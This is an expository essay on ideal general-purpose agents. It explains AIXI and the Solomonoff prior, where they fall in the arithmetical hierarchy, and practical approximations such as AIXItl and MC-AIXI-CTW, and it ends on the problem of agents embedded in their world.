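# Bounded Rationality and Principled Approximation in General-Purpose Agents

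## What would an ideal general-purpose agent do?

A general-purpose agent is a system that has to act well in environments its designer did not foresee, such as a robot for unmapped warehouses or a program that learns games without first having the rules. Theorists can write down in one line what such an agent ought to do with unlimited computation. Every agent that anyone can build has limited information, time, memory and computation, and *bounded rationality* is the study of good decision-making under those limits. A principled approximation would connect the ideal to agents that people can build. It is a shortcut that comes with a reason to believe the agent will not act much worse for taking it. Judging a shortcut requires knowing what it approximates, so the subject starts with the ideal, even though nobody can run it.

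### Agents, environments and value

The usual framework is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, which together form a percept $e_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The framework treats the agent as separate from its environment, which is reasonable for a chess program but simplifies the case of a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

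The *history* is the full record of both sides:

$$h_{<t}=a_1e_1\,a_2e_2\cdots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}.$$

A *policy* $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ gives a probability for each action after any history. An *environment* $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ gives a probability for each percept after any history and action. Both may depend on everything that has happened so far, and nothing guarantees that the agent can undo a mistake. (A lost video game starts again; a robot that has driven off a cliff does not.)

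What the agent wants is reward over the long run. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so later rewards usually count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per step. The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted sum:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now, and the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. Some authors multiply the value by $1-\gamma$ to keep it between 0 and 1.

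Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a much simpler kind of environment. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP) the latest observation, which then goes by the name of the state $s_t$, holds everything from the past that matters for what comes next:

$$P(s_{t+1},r_t\mid \text{whole past},a_t)=P(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Most games for the Atari 2600 console fit this description once one combines the last four screen images into one observation, as Leike points out. Shopping does not, because the shelves of the supermarket do not show what is missing at home. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) a state of this kind exists, but the agent sees only percepts that depend on it:

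$$s_t\sim T(\cdot\mid s_{t-1},a_t),\qquad e_t\sim O(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of the next hidden state and $O$ those of the percept. Any environment is a POMDP if whole histories count as states, so the assumption meaningfully restricts the environment only when the number of states is finite, and preferably small.

### Choosing in a known and an unknown environment

Suppose the agent knew the true environment $\mu$. Expected-utility maximisation then settles what it should do: follow a policy with the highest expected utility. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, takes utility to be the sum of future rewards, so the ideal policy is

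$$\pi^{*}_{\mu}=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

An ideal agent maximises the sum of its rewards, not just the next one. A chess program rewarded only for winning would play terribly if it maximised just the next reward, because almost every move earns nothing. If the agent has finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime, finding the best policy in a known, computable environment is laborious but possible in principle.

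Unknown environments are the hard case, and a faster computer alone does not help with them. Hutter observes that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough to compute an answer. They still lack a rule for what an agent should believe about a world it has not seen yet.

The Bayesian rule starts from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments and gives each a weight $w(\nu)$ before any evidence comes in. The agent then predicts with the weighted average, or *mixture*:

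$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the mixture does not predict. After each percept, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the percept, then rescales the weights. For example, if there are two candidates with equal weights, and one gave the percept probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If a deterministic candidate predicted a different percept, its weight becomes zero.

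This leaves the choice of the starting weights, and for an agent that must cope with anything the choice looks arbitrary. Ray Solomonoff's answer, from 1964, was to take the candidates to be programs. Feed a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, with the results of fair coin flips, and ask how likely it is that the output starts with the data $x$. A particular program of length $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so the answer is

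$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. This is the *Solomonoff prior*. A 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million, and a 30-bit program gets 1,024 times less. No program that fits the data drops out, but simple ones count for far more. Short programs in fact dominate the sum: according to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$.

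A theorem justifies the prior. If the data come from any computable probability distribution $\mu$, the squared differences between Solomonoff's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence of bits, have an expected total of at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, up to an additive constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this is about 347. The errors must therefore shrink toward zero, and they do so sooner in simpler worlds. The choice of universal computer changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. This is mostly harmless for pure prediction but matters more once the agent acts.

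### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter put the two pieces together: maximise expected reward, and use the Solomonoff prior, extended to programs that take actions as input, in place of the unknown true environment. He named the resulting agent AIXI. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for the action at step $t$ (in slightly different letters) as

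$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum runs over programs $q$, each of which is a candidate environment. The computer $U$ runs $q$ on a complete sequence of actions, from the agent's first step to its last, and the sum includes only programs that output the given sequence of percepts. The percepts before step $t$ have already occurred, so any program that gets one of them wrong is permanently excluded. AIXI learns only through this exclusion. The percepts from step $t$ onwards are one possible future, and the weights of the remaining programs add up to the credence that future deserves. Every program is deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic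 ones.

The square bracket holds the total reward the agent would collect in that future. This version has a fixed lifetime and no discounting.

Averaging and maximising alternate to the left of the bracket. Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ averages over the percepts the agent might receive, since it does not control them. Each $\max_a$ represents a later choice by the agent, which is assumed to pick the best action given what it has seen by then. (Strictly, the sums are not averages, because they are not divided by the total weight of the past. That divisor would be the same for every action, so it would not change which one is best.) The leftmost $\arg\max$ selects the action to take now. The agent takes it, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation with the longer history.

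AIXI values information because its decision rule finds the best next action for each possible observation before averaging over the observations. Suppose a prize of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and two steps remain. The agent can open a door at once, which ends the game, or first read a sign that names the correct door. Opening a door at once has an expected value of 1/2. If the agent reads the sign first, the rule finds the best door for each possible message, which is worth 1, so the average is also 1. If the rule chose both actions before averaging, the agent would have to choose a door before reading the sign, and the sign would be worth nothing. AIXI therefore needs no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AIXI, which seeks information only as far as it expects the information to increase its reward,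 with agents that receive a bonus for novelty.

A more compact definition, which also covers an infinite future, is that of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture,

$$\pi^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})=\arg\max_{a}Q^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $Q^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The two versions differ in one technical respect. Some programs stop producing output before step $m$. In the one-line rule such a program contributes nothing, not even the rewards it would have paid before it stopped. Leike showed that the rule therefore fails to maximise expected reward correctly, and the repair is to weight each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward only. He calls this a minor correction, which seems right.

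AIXI is the best agent only relative to a prior, which someone has to choose. By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. Hutter had also argued for AIXI on the grounds that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well everywhere and strictly better somewhere. Leike proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent. He also showed that an unlucky choice of universal computer can lock the agent into a bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. This can happen because the agent's estimates converge to the truth for the policy it follows, but not for the actions it never tries.

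Kim and Lee's work implies that an agent does not, in principle, need to predict its observations to behave near-optimally. AIXI predicts every percept in full, down to the pixels of a camera image. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only how much reward the coming steps will bring after each available action. It takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally acts at random. They prove that with enough experience its value comes arbitrarily close to the optimum, provided its set of predictors includes the correct one. The theorem concerns unlimited experience and does not address how much computation the agent needs.

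### Three kinds of approximation

AIXI is incomputable, so every working agent departs from it. People call all such departures approximations, but the word covers three different things.

An agent can compute *the same quantity less exactly* by looking ahead a limited number of steps, or by sampling possible futures instead of summing over all of them. The candidate environments and the description of the world stay the same. Error bounds for this kind of shortcut are often easy to find. With geometric discounting, Leike's bound on the error from stopping the calculation after $H$ steps is $\gamma^{H}$ times the largest possible value, which gives the figure of 459 steps for one per cent. The bound does not reduce the computation required. With ten actions and ten percepts, each step multiplies the number of futures by 100, so 459 steps give $10^{918}$ of them.

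An agent can also search *a smaller class of models* than AIXI, considering only programs of a certain form instead of every program. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Hutter described in 2012 as the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI so far, considers context trees, models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. It also samples possible futures, so its calculations are inexact too. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. Restricting the class carries a different risk from calculating inexactly. If no model in the class fits the world, extra computing time only brings the agent closer to the best answer within the class, which may be poor.

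An agent can also use *abstraction*, which means describing the world in fewer terms. Formally, an abstraction is a map $\phi$ from histories (or states) to a smaller set of abstract states, and the agent treats two histories as the same whenever $\phi(h)=\phi(h')$. Abstraction removes details from the agent's description of the world, so the agent cannot act differently when only those details differ, whereas a smaller class of models can still assign probabilities to every detail of a percept.

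The ideal agent uses no abstraction. Its states are complete histories, so it never visits the same state twice, and Hutter remarked in 2003 that there is no obvious similarity measure for merging them that would suit every purpose. He later proposed learning the map $\phi$ from experience, so that the merged histories behave like the states of an MDP. According to Leike, the search for a good criterion for selecting such maps had not succeeded as of 2016. By then, however, Hutter had proved strong bounds on how far the optimal values in the merged process can differ from the original ones, even where the merged states are not Markov.

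For example, a robot that delivers goods in a warehouse can be in any of 100 positions, and its battery has 4 levels. The warehouse also has 20 lamps that switch on or off at random at every step and do not affect the delivery task. A full description gives the robot's position, its battery level and whether each lamp is on. The robot's designer could cut short its planning, restrict the models it considers, or leave something out of the description.

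Resemblance to AIXI is not an adequate test of such decisions. Hutter called AIXI a gold standard for practical general-purpose programs to aim at. But Leike, who studied its properties extensively, thinks it describes a strong agent with the details of computation ignored, and does not prescribe how to build one. He notes that neural networks easily outperform programs that approximate AIXI directly. If he is right, working like AIXI is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a good agent. That leaves open which departures from the ideal can be justified, and by what standard.

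## How closely can the ideal agent be approached?

AIXI is incomputable, but incomputability comes in degrees. An ordinary program that runs for long enough can converge on some incomputable things but not others. How close a real agent can get to the ideal therefore depends on what "unlimited computing power" means, and people use the phrase in at least three senses.

### Three meanings of unlimited computing power

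The phrase can mean any finite amount. A function is *computable* if some program always stops with the right answer, whether that takes a second or a trillion years. Perfect chess is computable in this sense.

A looser standard lets the program run forever and keep revising its answer. A function is *limit computable* if the successive answers converge to the right one. For example, the halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, but the problem is limit computable. A procedure can start with the answer "no", run the given program, and change the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but a user who sees "no" may never find out whether it is final.

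The most generous reading adds an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether a program halts. A machine with this oracle can compute exactly the limit-computable functions, and it halts when it has the answer. If it may also revise its answers forever, it can approach functions that no ordinary program can. Repeating this step with ever stronger oracles produces the *arithmetical hierarchy*. Level 1 contains the computable functions, level 2 the limit-computable ones, and level 3 those that are limit computable with a halting oracle. Each level includes the ones below it.

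Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, hold that an ideal agent should be no higher than level 2, since an ordinary program cannot approximate anything above it. This is a sensible but weak minimum requirement. If a function is only limit computable, no program can calculate how long to wait for an answer of a given accuracy, because that would make the function computable. The answer available at a deadline may therefore be badly wrong, with no indication of the error.

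### Where the Solomonoff prior falls

A program can approach the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ prints the data $x$. The total only rises, and it converges to $M(x)$. It never provides an upper bound, because a short program that has run for years without printing anything may still print $x$.

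Prediction requires the ratio $M(xy)/M(x)$, the probability that the data $x$ continue with $y$. Estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise as the calculation proceeds, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that the ratio is limit computable but that no program can approach it from one side only. The ratio stays at level 2 of the arithmetical hierarchy even if the prior is rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to one.

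The prior may not stay limit computable under another seemingly harmless change, which excludes from the sum any program that eventually stops printing symbols. Deciding whether a program belongs in the sum then requires knowing whether it will keep printing forever. Leike and Hutter construct a universal computer for which this version of the prior is not limit computable. The same difficulty arises in AIXI.

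### Ties between actions, and worlds that stop

AIXI is incomputable because of the mixture of all programs it plans with, not because of planning itself. If an agent knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, a program can find a policy whose value is within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. It does this by looking ahead until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. The calculation may take impractically long, but it ends. The mixture's probabilities, however, can be computed only in the limit, which creates two obstacles for AIXI.

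One obstacle is that the agent cannot always tell when two actions are equally good. Consider a program that keeps improving its estimates of the two values and names whichever action currently looks better. If the true values differ, the estimates eventually settle into the right order, and the program settles on the better action. If the values are equal, the estimates can keep overtaking each other forever, so the program may never settle on an action even though either would do.

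Ties between actions can be a serious obstacle. Leike and Hutter describe an environment made up of infinitely many possible worlds. One action pays a reward of 1 forever in all of them. The other does so in world $i$ only if a certain condition on $i$ holds, for instance that a given program halts on input $i$. In this example, the two actions tie exactly when the program halts on every input. If an exactly optimal agent prefers the second action in a tie, its choice reveals whether the program halts on every input, which no limit procedure can determine in general.

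A program can avoid this problem by accepting a nearly optimal action. It keeps its current choice until another action looks better by more than some margin. Because the estimates converge, they can trigger only finitely many switches, and the program ends with an action whose value is within the margin of the best. The small losses at each step add up, but with geometric discounting, a margin just under $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ keeps the total below $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ may shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little by not being exactly optimal.

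The other obstacle lies in the definition of value, and comes from the programs that stop producing output. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future, the *iterative* value $W$, ignores the rewards such programs pay before they stop. The corrected version, the *recursive* value $V$, counts them. Leaving out the conditions on the past and on the actions, they are

$$W=\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}}\nu(e_{t:m})\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,\qquad V=\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{k=t}^{m}\sum_{e_{t:k}}\nu(e_{t:k})\,\gamma^{k-t}r_k .$$

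The recursive and iterative values agree if the environment is certain to continue. Suppose instead that one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. The recursive values are 1 and 0.01. The iterative values are 0 and 0.01, because a history that ends has probability zero of reaching a large $m$, so only rewards in worlds that continue forever count. An agent that maximises the iterative value therefore takes the second action and gives up 99 per cent of the available reward.

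The iterative value is also harder to compute. As $m$ grows, $W$ gains rewards but loses the worlds that have stopped in the meantime, so one has to know which worlds go on forever. With rewards that are never negative, the sum in $V$ can only grow. Like the prediction ratio, the recursive value is then a quotient of two quantities that a program can approach from below, so it is limit computable. Together with the tolerance for small errors, this yields the main positive result in Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*: a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon whose value is always within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. (That paper uses the letters $V$ and $W$ the other way round.)

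The bounds depend on which definition of AIXI one has in mind:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for a known environment that never stops | Level 2 at most | Level 1 |
| AIXI with recursive value | Level 3 at most; never level 1 | Level 2 at most; not level 1 for some machines |
| AIXI with iterative value and a fixed lifetime | Level 3 at most; never level 1 | Level 2 at most; not level 1 for some machines |
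| AIXI with iterative value and discounting | Level 4 at most; not level 2 for some machines | Level 3 at most; not level 2 for some machines |

"Machines" here are the universal computers that define the prior. The rows on a fixed lifetime concern a program that receives the lifetime as input and has to produce the best policy. For any single lifetime the problem is trivial, because the best policy is a finite list of instructions that some program already contains.

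Leike and Hutter (2018) state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable in the abstract of the journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Their proofs establish this only for the discounted iterative definition of value, with suitably chosen machines. For the recursive definition, which they consider the right one, they prove that exact AIXI is incomputable and no higher than level 3, which leaves open whether it is at level 2. Their stronger negative result for recursive value, the one about ties, concerns an agent that is optimal in a specially built environment, not in the Solomonoff mixture.

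### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

No computable predictor can be as good as Solomonoff's. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce scientific inference to a formal logic. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing the previous bits. The predictor is wrong every time, and the sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping its output.

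The defeating sequence can be simple. Suppose the prediction is always whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The first prediction is 0, so the first bit is 1. The second prediction is then 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so the third prediction is 0 and the third bit is 1. This pattern repeats, giving the sequence 101010…

The construction also works for predictors that give probabilities. The next bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, and the first $t$ bits together a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. Leike and Hutter use this to prove that the Solomonoff prior is incomputable. If it were computable, some program would generate the sequence that defeats it. Suppose that program has 1,000 bits. By the definition of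 the prior, every beginning of the sequence, however long, has a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. But by the construction, the first 1,001 bits have a probability of at most $2^{-1001}$, which is a contradiction.

They prove in a similar way that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose its policy were computable. Then there would be a computable environment that gives no reward as long as the agent follows that policy, and a reward of 1 at every step from the moment it deviates. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the reward it expects from that policy would fall towards zero. But the environment has positive weight in the prior because it is computable, and that weight never falls because the environment predicts every percept correctly. The expected reward for deviating therefore stays above a fixed positive number. At some point it would exceed the expected reward of AIXI's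 own policy, contradicting that policy's optimality. This argument does not depend on the choice of universal computer.

The diagonal argument also shows that more general predictors must be more complex. A program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its output. If the predictor has complexity $K(p)$, the sequence has complexity at most $K(p)+c$, where the constant $c$ is the same for all predictors. So a predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity above $n-c$. Shane Legg published this result in 2006. Solomonoff's prior can be defined in one line, but a computable predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on all computable sequences of up to a million bits of complexity must itself have roughly a million bits of complexity.

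Such predictors exist. Let $h$ be the number of programs of length $n$ or less that print an infinite sequence. A predictor with $h$ built in can run all programs up to length $n$ until $h$ of them have printed one more symbol than it has seen, and then follow the shortest of these that fits the data. Eventually only programs that print forever can pass this test, and the predictor drops each wrong one at its first mistake. Storing $h$ takes about $n$ bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. No general procedure can compute $h$ from $n$.

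Legg also showed that, beyond some level of complexity, powerful predictors exist but a sound mathematical theory cannot certify any of them. Suppose the theory could prove, for every $n$, that some particular predictor masters all sequences of complexity up to $n$. A short program could then search through the proofs and print that predictor. The program would need only a fixed number of bits plus those for writing down $n$, which is about 20 when $n$ is a million. For large $n$, the program would be shorter than $n-c$ bits, yet it would print a predictor of complexity above $n-c$, which is impossible.

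These are worst-case results. The sequence that defeats a predictor comes from a process that contains and runs the predictor. The weather does not do this, but other agents as powerful as the predictor might. For most purposes, the more important limit seems to be that more general predictors must be more complex, because this rules out a short, computable master algorithm even with unlimited time.

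Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte argued in 1995 that a computer can sometimes test a theory whose predictions are incomputable. Suppose a theory predicts an infinite series of numbers. The $n$-th number is 0 if program $n$ never halts, and otherwise it is the number of steps after which the program halts. No program can generate this series, but a program can check it as the numbers come in. If the $n$-th number is 57, the checking program runs program $n$ and rejects the theory unless program $n$ halts at step 57. If the number is 0, it keeps running program $n$ and rejects the theory if program $n$ ever halts. Any series that differs from the predicted one will eventually fail this check.

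The example relies on numbers of unlimited size. If the data are bits, the theory predicts a single sequence, and a computer could refute the theory if it were false, then the predictions are computable. A computer can run the test on all continuations of both possible next bits until it has refuted every continuation of one of them, and then predict the other bit.

### The ideal depends on the choice of machine

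All these results take the universal computer as given, but the choice of computer can drastically change what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter rely on a lemma that mixing a chosen environment into any universal mixture, with a weight of one half, produces another universal mixture. Several of their hardness results come from priors of this kind. They show that even an approximately optimal AIXI (with $\varepsilon=1/9$) may have to solve the halting problem by giving a weight of one half to an environment in which the better action depends on whether a program halts.

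In a 2015 paper on bad universal priors, Leike and Hutter used the freedom to choose the universal computer to attack the claim that AIXI is an objective ideal. In one of their constructions, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of $m$ steps. A new universal computer reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the computer flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program. Every mask is equally likely under the prior, so every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of percepts. Nothing the agent observes changes this, because past percepts carry no information about the later bits of the mask. All its actions are therefore equally good for its entire life. The computer is still universal, since its programs are longer than the originals by only a constant, $m$ bits.

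The same paper contains the construction described in the previous section, in which the prior makes the agent expect to never receive reward again if it leaves a given policy. Nobody would choose such machines on purpose, but the definition of a universal computer allows them, and there is no accepted criterion for a "natural" machine that would exclude them.

A bad prior can keep the agent from ever trying the actions that would correct it, so one response is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores for a whole planning horizon whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. With suitable discounting, including geometric discounting, the average gap between its value and the optimum goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the prior. Leike and Hutter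 constructed a limit-computable version with the same property. This guarantee is better founded than AIXI's, but it concerns only the infinite long run and doesn't protect a robot from driving off a cliff while exploring.

### AIXI with limits on time and length

Early on, Hutter proposed AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI. It considers only policies that are programs of at most $l$ bits and that run for at most $t$ steps in each cycle of action and percept. Every program has to output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A program could be chosen just because its estimate was too high, so AIXI*tl* first searches through all proofs up to a certain length and admits only programs proved never to overestimate their own value. In each cycle it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

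By this measure AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any agent within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof. It keeps AIXI's standard of value, the expected reward under the universal mixture, but excludes policies that are too long, too slow or too hard to verify. It needs about $t\cdot 2^{l}$ steps per cycle, in addition to the initial search for proofs. For $l=100$, which is less than 13 characters of text, the factor $2^{l}$ is about $1.27\times10^{30}$. Even with one step per program, a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. With a billion steps per program, it would take almost 3,000 times the age of the universe.

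AIXI*tl* therefore settles a question of principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical because it runs every short program in every cycle. A practical agent needs a class of models with enough structure that it can average over them without running each one.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, found such a class. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with a random search called Monte Carlo tree search, and its mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting.

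The models are *prediction suffix trees*. The agent writes its history as a string of bits, and a tree predicts the next percept bit from the most recent ones. It might look at the last bit, and if that is 0, also at the one before. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a probability that the next bit is 1. The agent learns this probability by counting. If a leaf has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimate is

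$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1},$$

so that one zero and three ones give 0.7. Bits that stand for the agent's own actions help to select the leaf, but the agent does not try to predict them and leaves them out of the counts.

The correct tree is unknown, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. The prior uses the length of a code for the tree's shape instead of the length of a program. With a maximum depth of 3, a tree that ignores the past has a one-bit code and a weight of 1/2, while the three-leaf tree in the example above has a five-bit code and a weight of 1/32. The prior favors simplicity as AIXI's does, but over a much smaller class of models.

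The class is still enormous. There are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and about 210 billion of depth up to 6. Context-tree weighting avoids going through them by storing one large tree that contains all the others. At each node $n$ it computes

$$P^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P^{n0}P^{n1}.$$

The first term is the probability of the data seen at that node if the tree stops there, and the second is their probability if it branches further. Nodes at the lowest level have only the first term. Expanding this formula from the top gives exactly the weighted sum over all the trees. At depth 6, a new bit changes only the seven nodes on one path, so the agent needs only seven updates to maintain an exact Bayesian average over 210 billion models.

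*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) applies this method with a single tree for all percept bits. The longer paper also has a version with a separate tree for each percept bit, so that the agent does not confuse, say, a reward bit with a camera image bit.

To choose an action, the agent simulates many possible futures. It builds a search tree in which its own choices alternate with percepts, and repeats four operations:

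1. Starting from the present, it follows the tree downwards. Where it has to pick an action, it prefers those that have done well or that it has seldom tried. Percepts come from the context trees at random, with the probabilities they predict.
2. When it reaches a future it has not tried before, it adds a node for it.
3. From there it plays on to the planning horizon with a simple rule, by default random actions.
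4. It adds up the rewards of the simulated future and updates the average at every node it passed through.

The rule for picking an action $a$ after a history $h$ is to maximise

$$\hat V(ha)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the average reward so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $T$ counts visits, and $C$ controls how much the agent explores. Suppose it has simulated 100 futures from some point, 80 with one action and 20 with another, with averages of 0.6 and 0.5. With $C=1$ the scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation tries the action with the lower average. As its visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, and it can do so after any number of simulations.

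The agent's model also learns during these simulations, because each simulated percept is added to the history that the context trees use for the next prediction. The search therefore accounts for the value of information as AIXI does. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that exhaustive planning with the same model would give, so more computing time removes the planning error but not the limits of the model.

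Veness and colleagues show that the model is good enough for environments that are stationary and *n-Markov*. An environment is n-Markov if the next percept depends only on the last $n$ steps and the current action, and *stationary* if this dependence never changes. With sufficiently deep trees, the total squared error of the agent's predictions in such an environment grows only logarithmically with time, so the average error goes to zero. The error in its estimates of value also goes to zero, though the bound on this error grows with the cube of the planning horizon. An optimal long-run average reward also requires an environment without irreversible mistakes.

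Veness and colleagues describe the results of their tests, which included the small games mentioned in the previous section, as encouraging. It had been in doubt whether a program derived from AIXI could learn several different tasks without changes to its design. The tests show that it can, though they don't show that the design scales.

The warehouse robot illustrates one reason to doubt that. Its percept has 7 bits for the position, 2 for the battery and 20 for the flickering lamps, which are irrelevant. Whatever the order of the bits, 20 lamp bits lie between one reading of the position and the next. A suffix tree can use an older bit only after branching on the more recent ones. To predict the next position from the last one, it needs more than a million branches ($2^{20}$), one for each pattern of lamps, and the robot has to learn the warehouse layout separately in each branch, from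 the few times it visits that branch. The environment is Markov, so the convergence theorem applies, but the error bound grows with the number of leaves, and the robot would wear out long before it had learned enough to be useful.

### Later approximations

Several successors relax the original model's restrictions. In one of them, Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie (2014) extended context-tree weighting to trees that can skip stretches of the recent past, so a tree need not branch on the lamps. The agent keeps the exact Bayesian average, but it still describes the world in terms of the bits from its sensors.

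Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, went further and let the agent describe its history with statements in a formal logic. The agent selects a useful set of these statements as its abstract state and runs a form of context-tree weighting on the sequence of states. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, where the original method could not handle the raw observations. The average over models is exact only once the agent has chosen its statements, and the agent's success depends on whether the available statements include the relevant ones.

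Other proposals reduce planning. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) defined Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions from its past ones. At each step it takes the action that looks best, assuming it will then act as predicted. This replaces AIXI's long alternation of averages and maxima with a single maximum, and they proved that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. Self-AIXI still uses a universal mixture, so it is also an incomputable ideal. Kim and Lee's AIQI (2026) also stops predicting percepts and forecasts only future reward.

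Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs, so that the networks might learn to predict roughly as Solomonoff's prior would. A trained network predicts quickly and has no explicit list of models to restrict. Training may bring it close to the Bayesian average on data like those it has seen, but there is no guaranteed bound on how far it can be from that average on other data.

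## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models?

AIXI and its approximations are modeled as separate from their environment, so nothing in the environment can read their memory, copy their program or cut their power. A real robot is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the environment it reasons about. Its computer takes up space, drains the battery and can break. Some of an embedded agent's limits would remain no matter how fast its computer was.

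### Agents inside and outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call *dualistic*, but they know of no comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

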